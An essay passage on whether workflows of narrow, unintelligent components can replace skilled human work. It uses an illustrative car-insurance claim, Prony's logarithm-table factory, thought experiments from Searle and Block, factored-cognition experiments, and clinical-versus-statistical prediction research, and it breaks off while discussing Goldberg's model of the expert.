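# Reproducing intelligent work with workflows of unintelligent systems

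## The claim and the terms it needs

Work that takes intelligence when a person does it, such as settling an insurance claim or diagnosing a skin lesion, usually consists of many smaller operations. Some writers on automation conclude that a machine need not be intelligent to replace the person. An organisation can divide the work into steps, give each step to a narrow system, and automate the handoffs between steps. The resulting workflow turns a request into finished work, although no part of it can do the whole job or tell whether the job has gone well. If these writers are right, people could lose work of this kind to machines long before any machine matches human intelligence.

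The idea has appeared in several forms. In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, Grace (2020) gives the example of toast. A person toasting bread over a fire watches it and adjusts, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a steady heat source for the right time, without monitoring it. Grace argues that an inflexible system that happens to fit a problem becomes worth the up-front investment once the problem comes up often enough, and frees flexible intelligence for other uses. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue that when the work of lawyers, doctors and accountants is broken into its component tasks, many of them turn out to be routine. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* goes further and describes AI as a range of services that perform tasks and could gradually automate human work thoroughly.

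### An insurance claim, step by step

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines claims management as verifying that a reported loss is covered, working out how much the insurer owes, and paying or denying the claim. The example here is a car claim adapted from a sample in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026). On 16 August 2025, a driver reports that he was on the highway "yesterday" when another car suddenly appeared on the opposite side and the two crashed. He says he tried to swerve but had no room, with concrete dividers and a light pole on the right. His mechanic puts the damage to his 2017 Honda at more than $37,000, which surprises him because he thinks the car is worth half that.

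Five components deal with the claim. The form reader's instruction comes from the same paper; the other components and their figures are illustrative.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Form reader | The driver's message and one fixed instruction | Named fields: accident on 2025-08-15, collision, 2017 Honda, $37,000 claimed; an empty value where the message lacks the information |
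| Policy lookup | Policy number and date of the accident | In force on that date; covers collisions; driver bears the first $500 |
| Cost estimate | Model, year and damaged parts | Repair cost $37,000; value of the car $18,000 |
| Fraud score | The fields above and the driver's earlier claims | A number between 0 and 1, here 0.12 |
| Payment rule | Everything the other four returned | Pay or refuse, and the amount |

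Nobody at the insurer has looked at the car. The insurer pays if the policy was in force and covers collisions, and the fraud score is below 0.6. Otherwise, it refuses the claim. The payment is the smaller of the repair cost and the car's value, minus the driver's share: min($37,000, $18,000) − $500 = $17,500.

The insurer Allianz already runs systems much like this one. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how it processes simple claims. Text recognition extracts the details from an uploaded invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and people handle uncertain cases. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which handles claims for food that spoils in Australian power cuts. Its seven specialised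 programs include separate ones for checking the cover, checking whether there was a storm, looking for signs of fraud and setting the amount. They finish in under five minutes, and then a person makes the payment decision.

A human claims handler does much that the five components do not. The duties in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* include interviewing the claimant and witnesses, inspecting the damage, reading police reports, consulting engineers, lawyers or doctors, and negotiating the settlement. Handlers must also know the right questions to ask. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the familiar skills as coverage analysis, loss valuation, negotiation and fraud detection. The example has a component for each of these except negotiation, which makes the match look closer than it is. A handler reading the driver's story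 might wonder how the other car reached him if the concrete dividers separated the two directions of traffic. There may well be an ordinary explanation, such as a gap in the dividers or dividers that stood at the roadside. But the form reader has no field for the question, so it never reaches the fraud score, and none of the five components can telephone the driver.

### The basic terms

A *step* is the smallest unit of work under consideration, done by one person or component; looking up the policy is a step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, an economic model of AI automation, use "step" in much the same way and reserve "task" for a run of consecutive steps that a firm gives to one worker. A *workflow* is the ordered set of steps that turns a request into a finished result, here the driver's message into $17,500. *Decomposition* is dividing the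 work into steps, and a *hand-off* is passing a result from one person or component to the next. A *component* is a system that does one kind of step and cannot do, or assess, the whole. For example, the policy lookup would return "in force" even if the driver had invented the accident.

A workflow also needs a *coordinator* to assign the steps, pass the results on and decide when the work is done. The coordinator may be a person, a program or a model. For the driver's claim, a few lines of code are enough because the order of the steps never changes. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the word "workflow" for this kind of arrangement, where language models and tools follow predefined code paths. It uses "agent" for systems in which a model directs its own process. The definition above is broader and leaves open what the coordinator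 is, because whether it has to be intelligent is a separate dispute.

*Judgement* means deciding a case that written rules do not settle, and it includes noticing that a rule should not apply. An *exception* is a case that the workflow's designers did not provide for. Both words are narrower here than in everyday use, because designers can write a surprising amount into rules. Insurance policies are full of clauses that restore cover which another clause has taken away. Insurers call these exceptions too, but a program can handle them. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on whole insurance claims, includes a worked medical claim in which an exclusion blocks payment only if

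$$X = e \wedge k \wedge v \wedge \neg z$$

is true. Here *e* means that the circumstance named in the exclusion is present, *k* that it has the required relation to the loss, *v* that the exclusion is legally and contractually effective, and *z* that some clause restores the cover. In the worked claim all four are true, so *X* is false and the exclusion has no effect. A similar clause for accidents lifts the waiting period at the start of the policy. The rest is arithmetic: 12,000 yuan of a 24,000-yuan bill counts towards the benefit, and the policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the remainder, which makes 7,000.

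That calculation needs no judgement once the truth values are known, but finding them may. *Evidence of the insurance markets learnings from the consumer duty*, a review by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes a British dispute over a phone claim that the insurer had refused because the customer had not got the handset's identity number blocked. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against financial firms, recommended siding with the customer, because the customer had done what he could to have the phone blocked and there was no other evidence against the claim. The insurer called this a slippery slope. But under *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, part of the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, it is unreasonable to reject a consumer's claim for breach of a condition unless the circumstances of the claim are connected to the breach.

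A payment rule with the line "handset not blocked: refuse" gets that customer wrong, and will get the next one like him wrong too. The designers can add an input for whether the loss was connected to the breach, as *k* does in the formula, but someone or something still has to judge that connection in each case, and there is no list of answers to consult. They could also add a line for customers who tried and failed to block their phones, and such customers would then no longer be exceptions. What counts as an exception therefore depends on how much the designers foresaw.

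### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a workflow can replace the claims handler may mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

The *ordinary-cases version* is the modest claim that, on ordinary cases, the workflow gives the same results as a competent person. Allianz's pet claims seem to support it, but the 49.7% is only the share of claims the insurer was willing to settle automatically, and doesn't show whether a handler would have paid the same amounts. *InsClaimBench* does compare people with general models, which are AI models that can attempt many kinds of work. Six of these models worked through 3,780 synthetic claims in car, property and health insurance and chose correctly between paying and refusing in 74 to 80% of cases. Four claims experts averaged 97% on a sample of about a tenth of the case families. The best model got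 95% of single rule judgements right, but got all the rules right in only 37% of claims.

That result is less direct evidence against the ordinary-cases version than it seems. The researchers asked each model for the payment decision in a separate request, without feeding its rule judgements into the experts' formulas, so they did not test the kind of workflow in the example. They also built most of the files by changing facts in a base claim to reverse a particular judgement, so those files are not typical of the claims an insurer ordinarily receives.

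According to the *exceptions version*, the workflow matches the competent person on exceptions too. Anyone who wants to replace all claims handlers without changing what customers get needs this version to be true. Allianz does not rely on it, since its Australian system sends possible rejections to experienced handlers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not seem to expect workflows to replace all claims handlers soon. It projects that the number of American jobs in claims work, 389,700 in 2025, will fall by only 6% by 2035.

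Susskind and Susskind offer an argument that could support the exceptions version. They think we should ask what problem judgement solves, rather than how a machine could exercise it. They answer that judgement deals with uncertainty. Clients want help when facts are unclear or information is ambiguous, and a machine with far more data can often handle that better than a person. Their example is a Stanford system that classifies skin lesions about as accurately as leading dermatologists by looking for similarities with 129,450 past cases, without copying a dermatologist's reasoning. The argument is persuasive for cases that are hard to decide but resemble earlier ones. In the phone claim, however, the facts do not seem to have been in much doubt, and the difficulty was seeing that a clear condition led to an unfair refusal. More data about past refusals might only have made this one look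 more normal.

The *changed-product version* of the claim is that an organisation can do without the person, even if what it delivers is no longer the same. An article in UnHerd gives the example of smart meters. A small box in the meter cupboard sends the readings, so no one had to build a robot that knocks on the door and finds the meter. The article adds that this would not work for a hairdresser, since cutting hair is the whole point of the job. A car insurer could make a similar change by replacing repair cover with a fixed payment, set by the age of the car, whenever the car's sensors record a collision. No one would need to assess the damage, but the driver would have bought a different kind of insurance.

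Readers of Grace's essay *Automated intelligence is not AI* raised this point in the comments. One distinguished replacing mental work from automating it, using the example of a toaster, which removes the need for mental work without automating it because it makes no decisions about the bread. Another noted that Grace's example of a rabbit-shaped chocolate mould spares the confectioner from knowing what a rabbit looks like, but somebody had to do that thinking when making the mould. Both remarks seem right. A smart meter is strong evidence that a company can manage without meter readers, but very weak evidence that a workflow could do everything a meter reader did.

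None of the three versions depends on whether the workflow understands anything. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how AI researchers came to judge machines by how well they perform a task, whatever the method, after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The ordinary-cases and exceptions versions use that standard, and the changed-product version sets an even lower one.

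### What counts as unintelligent

For this claim, a component is *unintelligent* if it follows a fixed procedure or does one narrow operation without being able to tell whether the operation suits the case. Very different components in the insurance example fit this definition. The policy lookup is a table. The fraud score could be a linear formula, which multiplies a few values, such as the number of earlier claims or the days since the policy began, by fixed weights and adds the products. A person can work out by hand what either will return. The form reader is a small language model with one fixed instruction: extract the information, write dates in a standard format, and return an empty value instead of making assumptions. To convert "yesterday" to 2025-08-15, it has to combine the word with the submission date, although nobody wrote a rule for that.

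Such a model can do one step very well. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), Mo, Quan and colleagues took an eight-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and trained it further on about two million past car-warranty claims. Its only job was to write down the repair, given the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault. On 200 test claims, human graders accepted 81.5% of its answers, and 92% where the records were clean, which put it ahead of much larger commercial models. Before the extra training, and with no instruction about format, the same model gave a usable answer in only 8% of cases. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models are powerful enough for many such jobs because the jobs are specialised and repeat with little variation.

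After training, Mo and colleagues' model returned a well-formed repair for all 200 claims, as the next component requires. But a claim that should never have reached the model may also come out looking like all the others, and in that respect a language model can be as unintelligent a component as a lookup table. A warning flag for uncertain cases, like the one in Allianz's system, makes the classification harder. It catches the smudged invoice but would probably miss the phone claim, where every field was presumably legible and only the refusal was wrong.

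A leading general model does not fit the description. The models in *InsClaimBench* could decide on the cover and calculate the payout from a complete claim file, though with many mistakes, and such a model in the form reader's place could in principle pick out the concrete dividers if its instruction allowed it. A workflow with such a model at every step might save an insurer a lot of labour, but its success would not show that unintelligent parts suffice. Older statements of the claim did not have to make this distinction. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that the report neglected foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many uses) and left the impression that each task in the economy would have a separate model, trained from scratch. The word "agent", which Allianz uses for the seven parts of Nemo, now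 covers both sorts of system, so one has to check which sort a workflow uses before counting it for or against the claim.

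## Splitting mental work into steps that need no understanding

In 1793 the French government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, for new mathematical tables. Surveyors and astronomers depended on such tables to simplify their calculations. With a table of logarithms, for example, they could multiply two long numbers by looking up the logarithm of each, adding the logarithms, and finding the number whose logarithm was the sum. The revolutionary government wanted to divide the right angle decimally instead of into 90 degrees, which made the old trigonometric tables useless. It also wanted the new tables to be the most impressive ever computed.

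In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a notice he read to the French Academy of Sciences in 1824, Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish his tables with the usual methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on how pin makers divide their work, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Some of this account may be embellished. Prony added that his teaching at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, but *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) points out that the school did not exist yet.

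### The table factory

Prony divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental values. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers, which they wrote along the top line of large ruled sheets. Clerks then filled in the other 99 lines of each sheet by adding and subtracting. They needed no other mathematics, and most had no idea what the numbers were for. Prony estimated that there were 70 or 80 clerks, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. He also estimated that at most 1% of the tables' roughly 2.3 million numbers came directly from formulas, and the clerks calculated the rest.

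The factory was probably smaller than that. Roegel went through the survey's staff lists and thinks that no more than 20 or 25 clerks ever worked on the tables at once. His rough calculation supports this. The tables held about 400,000 logarithms and sines, and the staff computed each twice. If a clerk managed 100 correct values a day, that was 8,000 days' work, which 16 clerks could finish in 500 days. Roegel also doubts the popular story that the clerks were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, though perhaps two or three of them were.

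Prony's project also differed somewhat from Smith's pin factory, where each worker performs a different operation on the same pin. Prony's clerks all performed the same operation on different sheets, and the only hand-offs that mattered were between the groups.

Prony checked the results in two ways. Two sets of clerks computed every sheet separately, and the calculators compared the copies. The calculators also worked out the true value at regular intervals (every 200th number in the main table of logarithms), so a clerk who had added correctly would end very close to the value that began the next interval.

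The comparison made the copies agree but did not ensure that they were right. Roegel examined samples from both manuscripts and found that, in most of the tables, an error in one is almost certain to appear in the other. He infers that when two sheets differed, somebody reworked one until they matched. He also quotes the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who remarked in 1834 that three or more of Prony's clerks, working separately, sometimes returned the same wrong number. Both manuscripts give the logarithm of 1082 with a wrong tenth decimal. Prony noticed that his value differed from the one Henry Briggs had published in 1624 and concluded that Briggs had made the mistake.

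Prony claimed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the clerks with the most limited intelligence, but the evidence is thin. The two manuscripts differ most in the logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000, which the calculators, who knew far more mathematics than the clerks, seem to have computed themselves. In one stretch of 120 values that Roegel compared, 114 disagree, mostly in the last digits. But nobody seems to have compared the copies of this part properly, so the disagreement may only mean that Prony checked the clerks' work more carefully than the calculators'.

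### Why addition was enough

The method of differences let the clerks work without multiplication. A simple example is the formula x² + x + 41, which Charles Babbage later used to test his first calculating machine. The first difference is how much an entry exceeds the one before it, and the second difference is how much the first difference grows from one entry to the next.

| x | x² + x + 41 | Difference to the next entry | Second difference |
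|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

With f(x) standing for the formula, a little algebra explains the constant last column:

$$f(x+1) - f(x) = 2x + 2, \qquad (2(x+1) + 2) - (2x + 2) = 2.$$

Somebody who knows the formula writes 41, 2 and 2 on the top line. From then on the clerk only adds. The next entry is 41 + 2 = 43, and the next difference is 2 + 2 = 4. Then 43 + 4 = 47 and 4 + 2 = 6, then 47 + 6 = 53, and so on. The clerk never squares anything and need not know that a formula exists. The first forty entries are all prime numbers, but the forty-first, 1,681, is 41 × 41. A clerk who gets there by adding 80 to 1,601 has no reason to notice that this entry is not prime.

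The clerk also would not notice a wrong starting value. If the top line gives the first difference as 3 instead of 2, the table runs 41, 44, 49, 56. Every addition is correct, but every entry after the first is wrong. A second clerk with the same top line would produce the same table.

Logarithms are harder than this, because none of their differences is ever exactly constant. Over a short stretch, though, the higher differences change so little that a clerk can treat the last one as constant. For the main table of logarithms, the calculators therefore supplied a starting value and up to six differences, and began again after 200 numbers. The mathematicians had to decide how many decimals each difference needed. Roegel gives the error that builds up by the end of such a stretch, leaving aside the clerks' own rounding:

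$$E = E_0 + 200E_1 + 19{,}900E_2 + 1{,}313{,}400E_3 + \dots$$

Here *E₀* is the error in the starting logarithm, *E₁* the error in its first difference, *E₂* the error in its second, and so on. An error in the third difference grows more than a millionfold after 200 lines. The higher differences therefore need more decimals than the logarithm itself, which no clerk could have worked out from the sheet.

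But the mathematicians had not foreseen every choice involved in adding and subtracting, and left some to the people doing the work. Because the columns had different numbers of decimals, a clerk had to round each difference before adding it to the next column, and there was more than one way to round. Roegel found that the manuscripts mix at least two methods of rounding and do not always hold the same difference constant. He thinks that some calculators or clerks may have found better methods by themselves, and that their superiors may have kept these methods when the results improved but not applied them everywhere.

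### From clerks to a machine

Three decades later, the English mathematician Charles Babbage described in a letter to the chemist Humphry Davy a small machine he had built that could produce any table with a constant second difference. Set to compute x² + x + 41, it produced thirty entries in two and a half minutes. A friend copying down the numbers kept ahead of it at first, but not once the entries reached four figures.

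Babbage then worked out how many workers a larger machine would have saved Prony. The calculators would set its wheels to the values they had written on the top line, and the machine would do all the clerks' work. By his count, the staff would fall from 96 to 12. If Roegel is right about the clerks, Prony's staff numbered under 40, and the saving would have been much smaller. Babbage never completed a full-sized machine.

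Babbage thought one or two mathematicians would now be enough to remake the tables, because Prony's group had already found and published the formulas. When the government asked for a shorter version of the trigonometric tables, Prony's own staff finished it in nine days, and Roegel is confident that they took the starting values for the sines from the great tables. The clerks didn't need to understand the mathematics because other people had already worked out the formulas and top lines.

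Babbage saw the division of mental work mainly as a way to reduce cost. Smith had argued that dividing work makes people faster at it. Babbage's *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) adds that it lets an employer buy exactly the skill each step requires. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence, and an accomplished mathematician should not spend his time adding. The book's chapter *On the Division of Mental Labour* presents Prony's tables as proof that the principle works for mental operations as well as for pin-making. The tables are good evidence that it works for calculation, but Prony did not have to discover how to break a table of logarithms into additions, because mathematicians had understood differences long before him.

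Alan Turing described a clerk's job precisely in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), where "computer" still means a person. The computer works on squared paper. At any moment he sees a limited number of squares and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. Together these determine whether he changes a symbol, looks at a nearby square, or enters a different state. To add 6 to 47, for instance, he sees the 7 and the 6, writes 3, and enters a state that amounts to "carry one". Then he moves left, sees the 4, and writes 5. Turing chose operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further, and a machine can do each of them.

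He also considers a human computer who wants to stop in the middle. The computer can leave a note saying how to go on, and the note then replaces his state of mind. A different person could presumably continue from the note, so a thousand people could carry out the whole calculation in turn, each needing only a few symbols and a short instruction at any time.

Turing's later paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) stresses that the human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". That describes the job more than the person. Prony's clerks could presumably question a column that looked odd, and some may have improved the method. A machine in the same job would do neither, so replacing the clerks removes a little judgement that the design didn't rely on. People may not notice the loss until the top line is wrong.

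### Minds made of simpler agents

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that minds work in much the same way. Daniel Dennett uses this idea in *Brainstorms* (1978) to answer an old problem. If we explain seeing by imagining a little man in the head who looks at the images, we have to explain how the little man sees. Dennett replies that we can use little men in the explanation as long as each is stupider than the one he helps to explain. A committee of narrow specialists can replace the clever little man, and a larger committee of still narrower specialists can replace each of them. The agents at the lowest level only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, which a machine can do.

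In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, uses the example of a child building a tower of blocks. In the child's mind, an agent called Builder activates three others, which choose a place for the tower, add a block, and determine when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block activates others to find one, pick it up and put it in place. From outside, Builder seems to know how to make towers, but it only switches on other agents. Minsky claims that intelligence comes from joining such mindless agents in the right way.

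Dennett and Minsky argue that some arrangement of stupid agents would be intelligent. That possibility is hard to deny, because a brain consists of cells and no single cell understands anything. But they don't supply the arrangement, which is what someone needs to divide an insurance claim or a medical diagnosis into steps. Even "find a block", which sounds like a simple step, requires solving a vision problem that occupied researchers for decades. Evolution and years of learning arranged the parts of a brain, and the designer of a workflow has to find an arrangement faster than that.

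### Three thought experiments against them

The best-known objection is John Searle's. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagines sitting in a locked room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, which identify the symbols only by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He is in effect one of Prony's clerks with much longer instructions, and he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese, since the computer would have nothing that he lacks in the room.

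Many critics reply that the man is only one component, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand a word. Critics can say that his head would now contain a second system, whose understanding he can't access. Others propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle replies that the cameras' signals would reach him as more symbols.

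The critics seem right that very little follows from the man's ignorance of Chinese. Prony's clerks did not know what a logarithm was, but it does not follow that nobody in the office knew, or that the tables were wrong. However, the critics' reply is only an objection to Searle's inference, and gives no reason to think that the room understands Chinese.

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagines a billion people in China, linked by radio, who each follow one simple rule about when to send a signal and who together control an artificial body just as a brain would. Functionalists hold that to have a mind is to have parts that affect one another in the right pattern. The nation has that pattern, yet it seems very odd to suppose that it could, as a whole, feel pain. The usual reply is that it would seem just as odd to suppose this of a hundred billion cells if we didn't already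 know that brains made of them can feel pain. Block accepts that being made of little people does not by itself rule out experience. He imagines a traveller whose body gradually comes to consist of matter made of tiny inhabited spaceships, and who would presumably go on feeling things as before.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a conversation machine that only looks things up. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next line. It would pass as an intelligent speaker, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He argues that the machine need only be conceivable to show that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaving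 intelligently. It seems impossible to build, because even with only two sensible choices at each word, a conversation of 300 words could go in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

None of these arguments rules out unintelligent parts producing the behaviour. Searle assumes that the room gives perfect answers and disputes only whether it understands, while Block's nation example is about experience. Neither argument helps an insurer work out whether five components will pay the right claims. For the same reason, Luciano Floridi can say that machines have separated successful action from intelligence without having to answer Searle.

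The lookup machine is different, because the reason nobody could build it does concern behaviour. Its designers would have to foresee every conversation, and it could not reply in any they left out. Real workflows replace the table with something shorter, such as a formula or a set of rules. This works well if somebody has already found a structure that the cases share. The table of values of x² + x + 41 is endless, but three numbers and an instruction to add are enough to generate it. Nobody has found anything as short for deciding when an insurer's refusal would be unfair.

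### When nobody knows the method

Babbage later designed a far more general machine, which could carry out arithmetic operations in any order. But *The Analytical Engine* limits it to formulas for which the mathematician "can indicate the method of solution". The thought experiments also assume that the method is known, since Searle's rule book and Block's table already exist when the stories begin. A lot of professional work has no such rule book. The case for workflows would be much stronger if people could divide up a problem without already knowing how to solve it.

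Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this may be possible. He was looking for a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too complex for any one person to judge. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016) describes a person who has to answer a question and can ask a machine smaller questions. The machine answers each one exactly as the same person would if he had a machine like it. Each smaller question can therefore be split again, which creates a tree of people who each handle a manageable piece. Christiano hopes the tree as a whole can answer questions far beyond any person in it.

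Suppose we want to know how many characters die in a 400-page novel, and each person has time to read only one page. 400 readers can each report on a page, 20 more people can each combine 20 reports, and one person can combine the results. All 421 people do something easy, although the reports will need names to avoid counting the same death twice. Now suppose the novel is a detective story and the question is who committed the murder. The reader of page 30 sees a man wind his watch with his left hand and leaves it out of the report, because the detail matters only to someone who has also read page 350. The form reader in the insurance example left out the concrete dividers in the same way.

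In Christiano's scheme, the person at the top can deal with this by asking again. Once left-handedness becomes important on page 350, he can send down a new question about who uses which hand. But somebody has to realise that this is the question to ask, which may require having most of the story in mind at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that many people who are not clever enough for a problem can be combined into a system that is. The main question is whether every hard insight can be reached by easy steps, and whether people who can see only the next step would find the right sequence.

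The research organisation Ought tested this idea, which it called *factored cognition*, by experiment. At first its participants broke questions down and worked out the answers themselves, but in 2019 Ought switched to having them break down the job of checking experts' answers. By October of that year, according to Ought's progress update, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. In one experiment, judges who could read only 650 characters, about a short paragraph, had to choose between answers from an honest expert and one who was trying to mislead them.

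Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports an experiment with film reviews. The researchers wrote arguments of one to five steps for true and false claims about a review, and supported them with quotations. A participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and judged whether it was valid. If the method worked, an argument for a false claim would contain at least one step that looked wrong by itself.

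Participants exposed some false claims by picking out an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments this short. For example, a step might say that the critic disliked the ending because he wrote that the last ten minutes "belong to another film". One participant accepts this as a complaint, while another objects that the critic may have hated everything before the last ten minutes. Both readings are reasonable. One more paragraph of the review would probably settle the matter, but under the experiment's design participants were not allowed to see it.

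The experiment is a weak test of Christiano's idea, because his tree could have thousands of people in it, and they could ask for the missing paragraph. Ought expected larger trees, other kinds of evidence and better guidelines to improve the results. The experiment is more discouraging for workflows of unintelligent components. Ought's participants were people with a lifetime's knowledge of what critics mean, and they still had trouble with single steps out of context. Their job was also easier than dividing up a problem from scratch, because the researchers who wrote the arguments had already divided it.

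Likewise, in later attempts to give the steps to language models, a person or a capable model usually decides what the steps will be. Prony could fill his third group with people who knew only how to add and subtract because his mathematicians knew exactly what to ask of them. In Christiano's tree, nobody has that knowledge at the start, so everyone who splits a question has to understand it well enough to see which smaller questions would help. A clerk who can only add could answer some of the questions at the bottom of the tree, but couldn't work out which questions to ask.

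## Replacing an expert's judgement with a formula

Workers who can only add can help predict human behaviour as well as compute tables of logarithms. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to see whether he could predict which prisoners would commit new crimes after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess chose 21 facts about each man, including his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job. He scored each fact 1 or 0 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

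Two prison psychiatrists also predicted whether the men would succeed or fail on parole. The first was right in 85% of favourable predictions and 30% of unfavourable ones, and the second in 80% and 51%. Burgess's method, with ten points as the cut-off, was right in 86% and 51%. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

### Building the rule

Burgess's method is a *statistical prediction rule*. To build one, a designer chooses the cues (facts that seem connected with the outcome), codes each cue as a number, gives each number a weight, adds up the results, and sets a cut-off that turns the total into a decision. Burgess gave every cue the same weight. A designer who has enough past cases with known outcomes can calculate the weights instead. The prediction for a new case is then

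$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where the *x*'s are the cues and the *b*'s are the numbers that would have made the squared errors on the past cases as small as possible.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that designers can often skip this calculation. The rule that Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recommends is

$$S = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k, \qquad z_i = \pm\frac{x_i - \text{average of } x_i}{\text{standard deviation of } x_i}$$

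with a plus sign if a higher value of the cue points to a better outcome and a minus sign if it points to a worse one. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, puts all the cues on the same scale. Without this step, a test score of 750 would swamp a grade average of 3.3.

Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with the better test score and the other with the better grades. The table adds a third cue, how selective the applicant's college was, rated from 1 to 6. The averages, standard deviations and selectivity ratings are illustrative.

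| Cue | Average (standard deviation) | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | 650 (50) | 750, so +2.0 | 680, so +0.6 |
| College grades | 3.5 (0.2) | 3.3, so −1.0 | 3.7, so +1.0 |
| College selectivity | 3 (1) | 3, so 0 | 4, so +1.0 |
| Total | | +1.0 | +2.6 |

A department with a cut-off of 2 would admit B and reject A. Suppose a rule fitted to past students' records predicts a rating out of five as 3.2 + 0.3*z₁* + 0.2*z₂* + 0.1*z₃*. A's predicted rating is 3.6 and B's is 3.68, so B still comes first, but narrowly. With equal weights on grades and selectivity, A would come first only if the test had more than twice the weight of either.

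### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like Burgess's in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and he wanted the expert and the formula to have the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts about 20 studies in the book. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Meehl had first scored one study as a win for the experts, but it should have counted as a tie.

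The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. In the breakdown Recht gives, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In other analyses of the same studies, the experts were clearly better in as many as 16%. In a later review of 48 comparisons, the results favoured the formula in 52% and the expert in 10%.

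The experts did about as well as the formula, or better, in slightly more than half of Grove's studies, so the advantage of formulas is smaller than people sometimes make it sound. But an employer who wants to replace an expert only needs a formula that does as well, because the formula costs almost nothing to run.

Recent work gives reasons for caution about both expert judgement and formulas. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the evidence that jury consultants help lawyers choose jurors as limited and mixed, and some early studies questioned whether the consultants' predictions reliably beat chance. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 variables, to assess over a million defendants. *Psychological AI* says that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no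 experience of the task, and favours a much simpler method of selecting a few cues, fitting their weights and rounding them.

### A formula copied from the expert

To fit weights, a designer needs to know how past cases turned out, but often nobody does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed fitting the formula to the expert's own answers instead. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on these scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

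Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the improvement was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

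Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. His equations separate this effect from the others:

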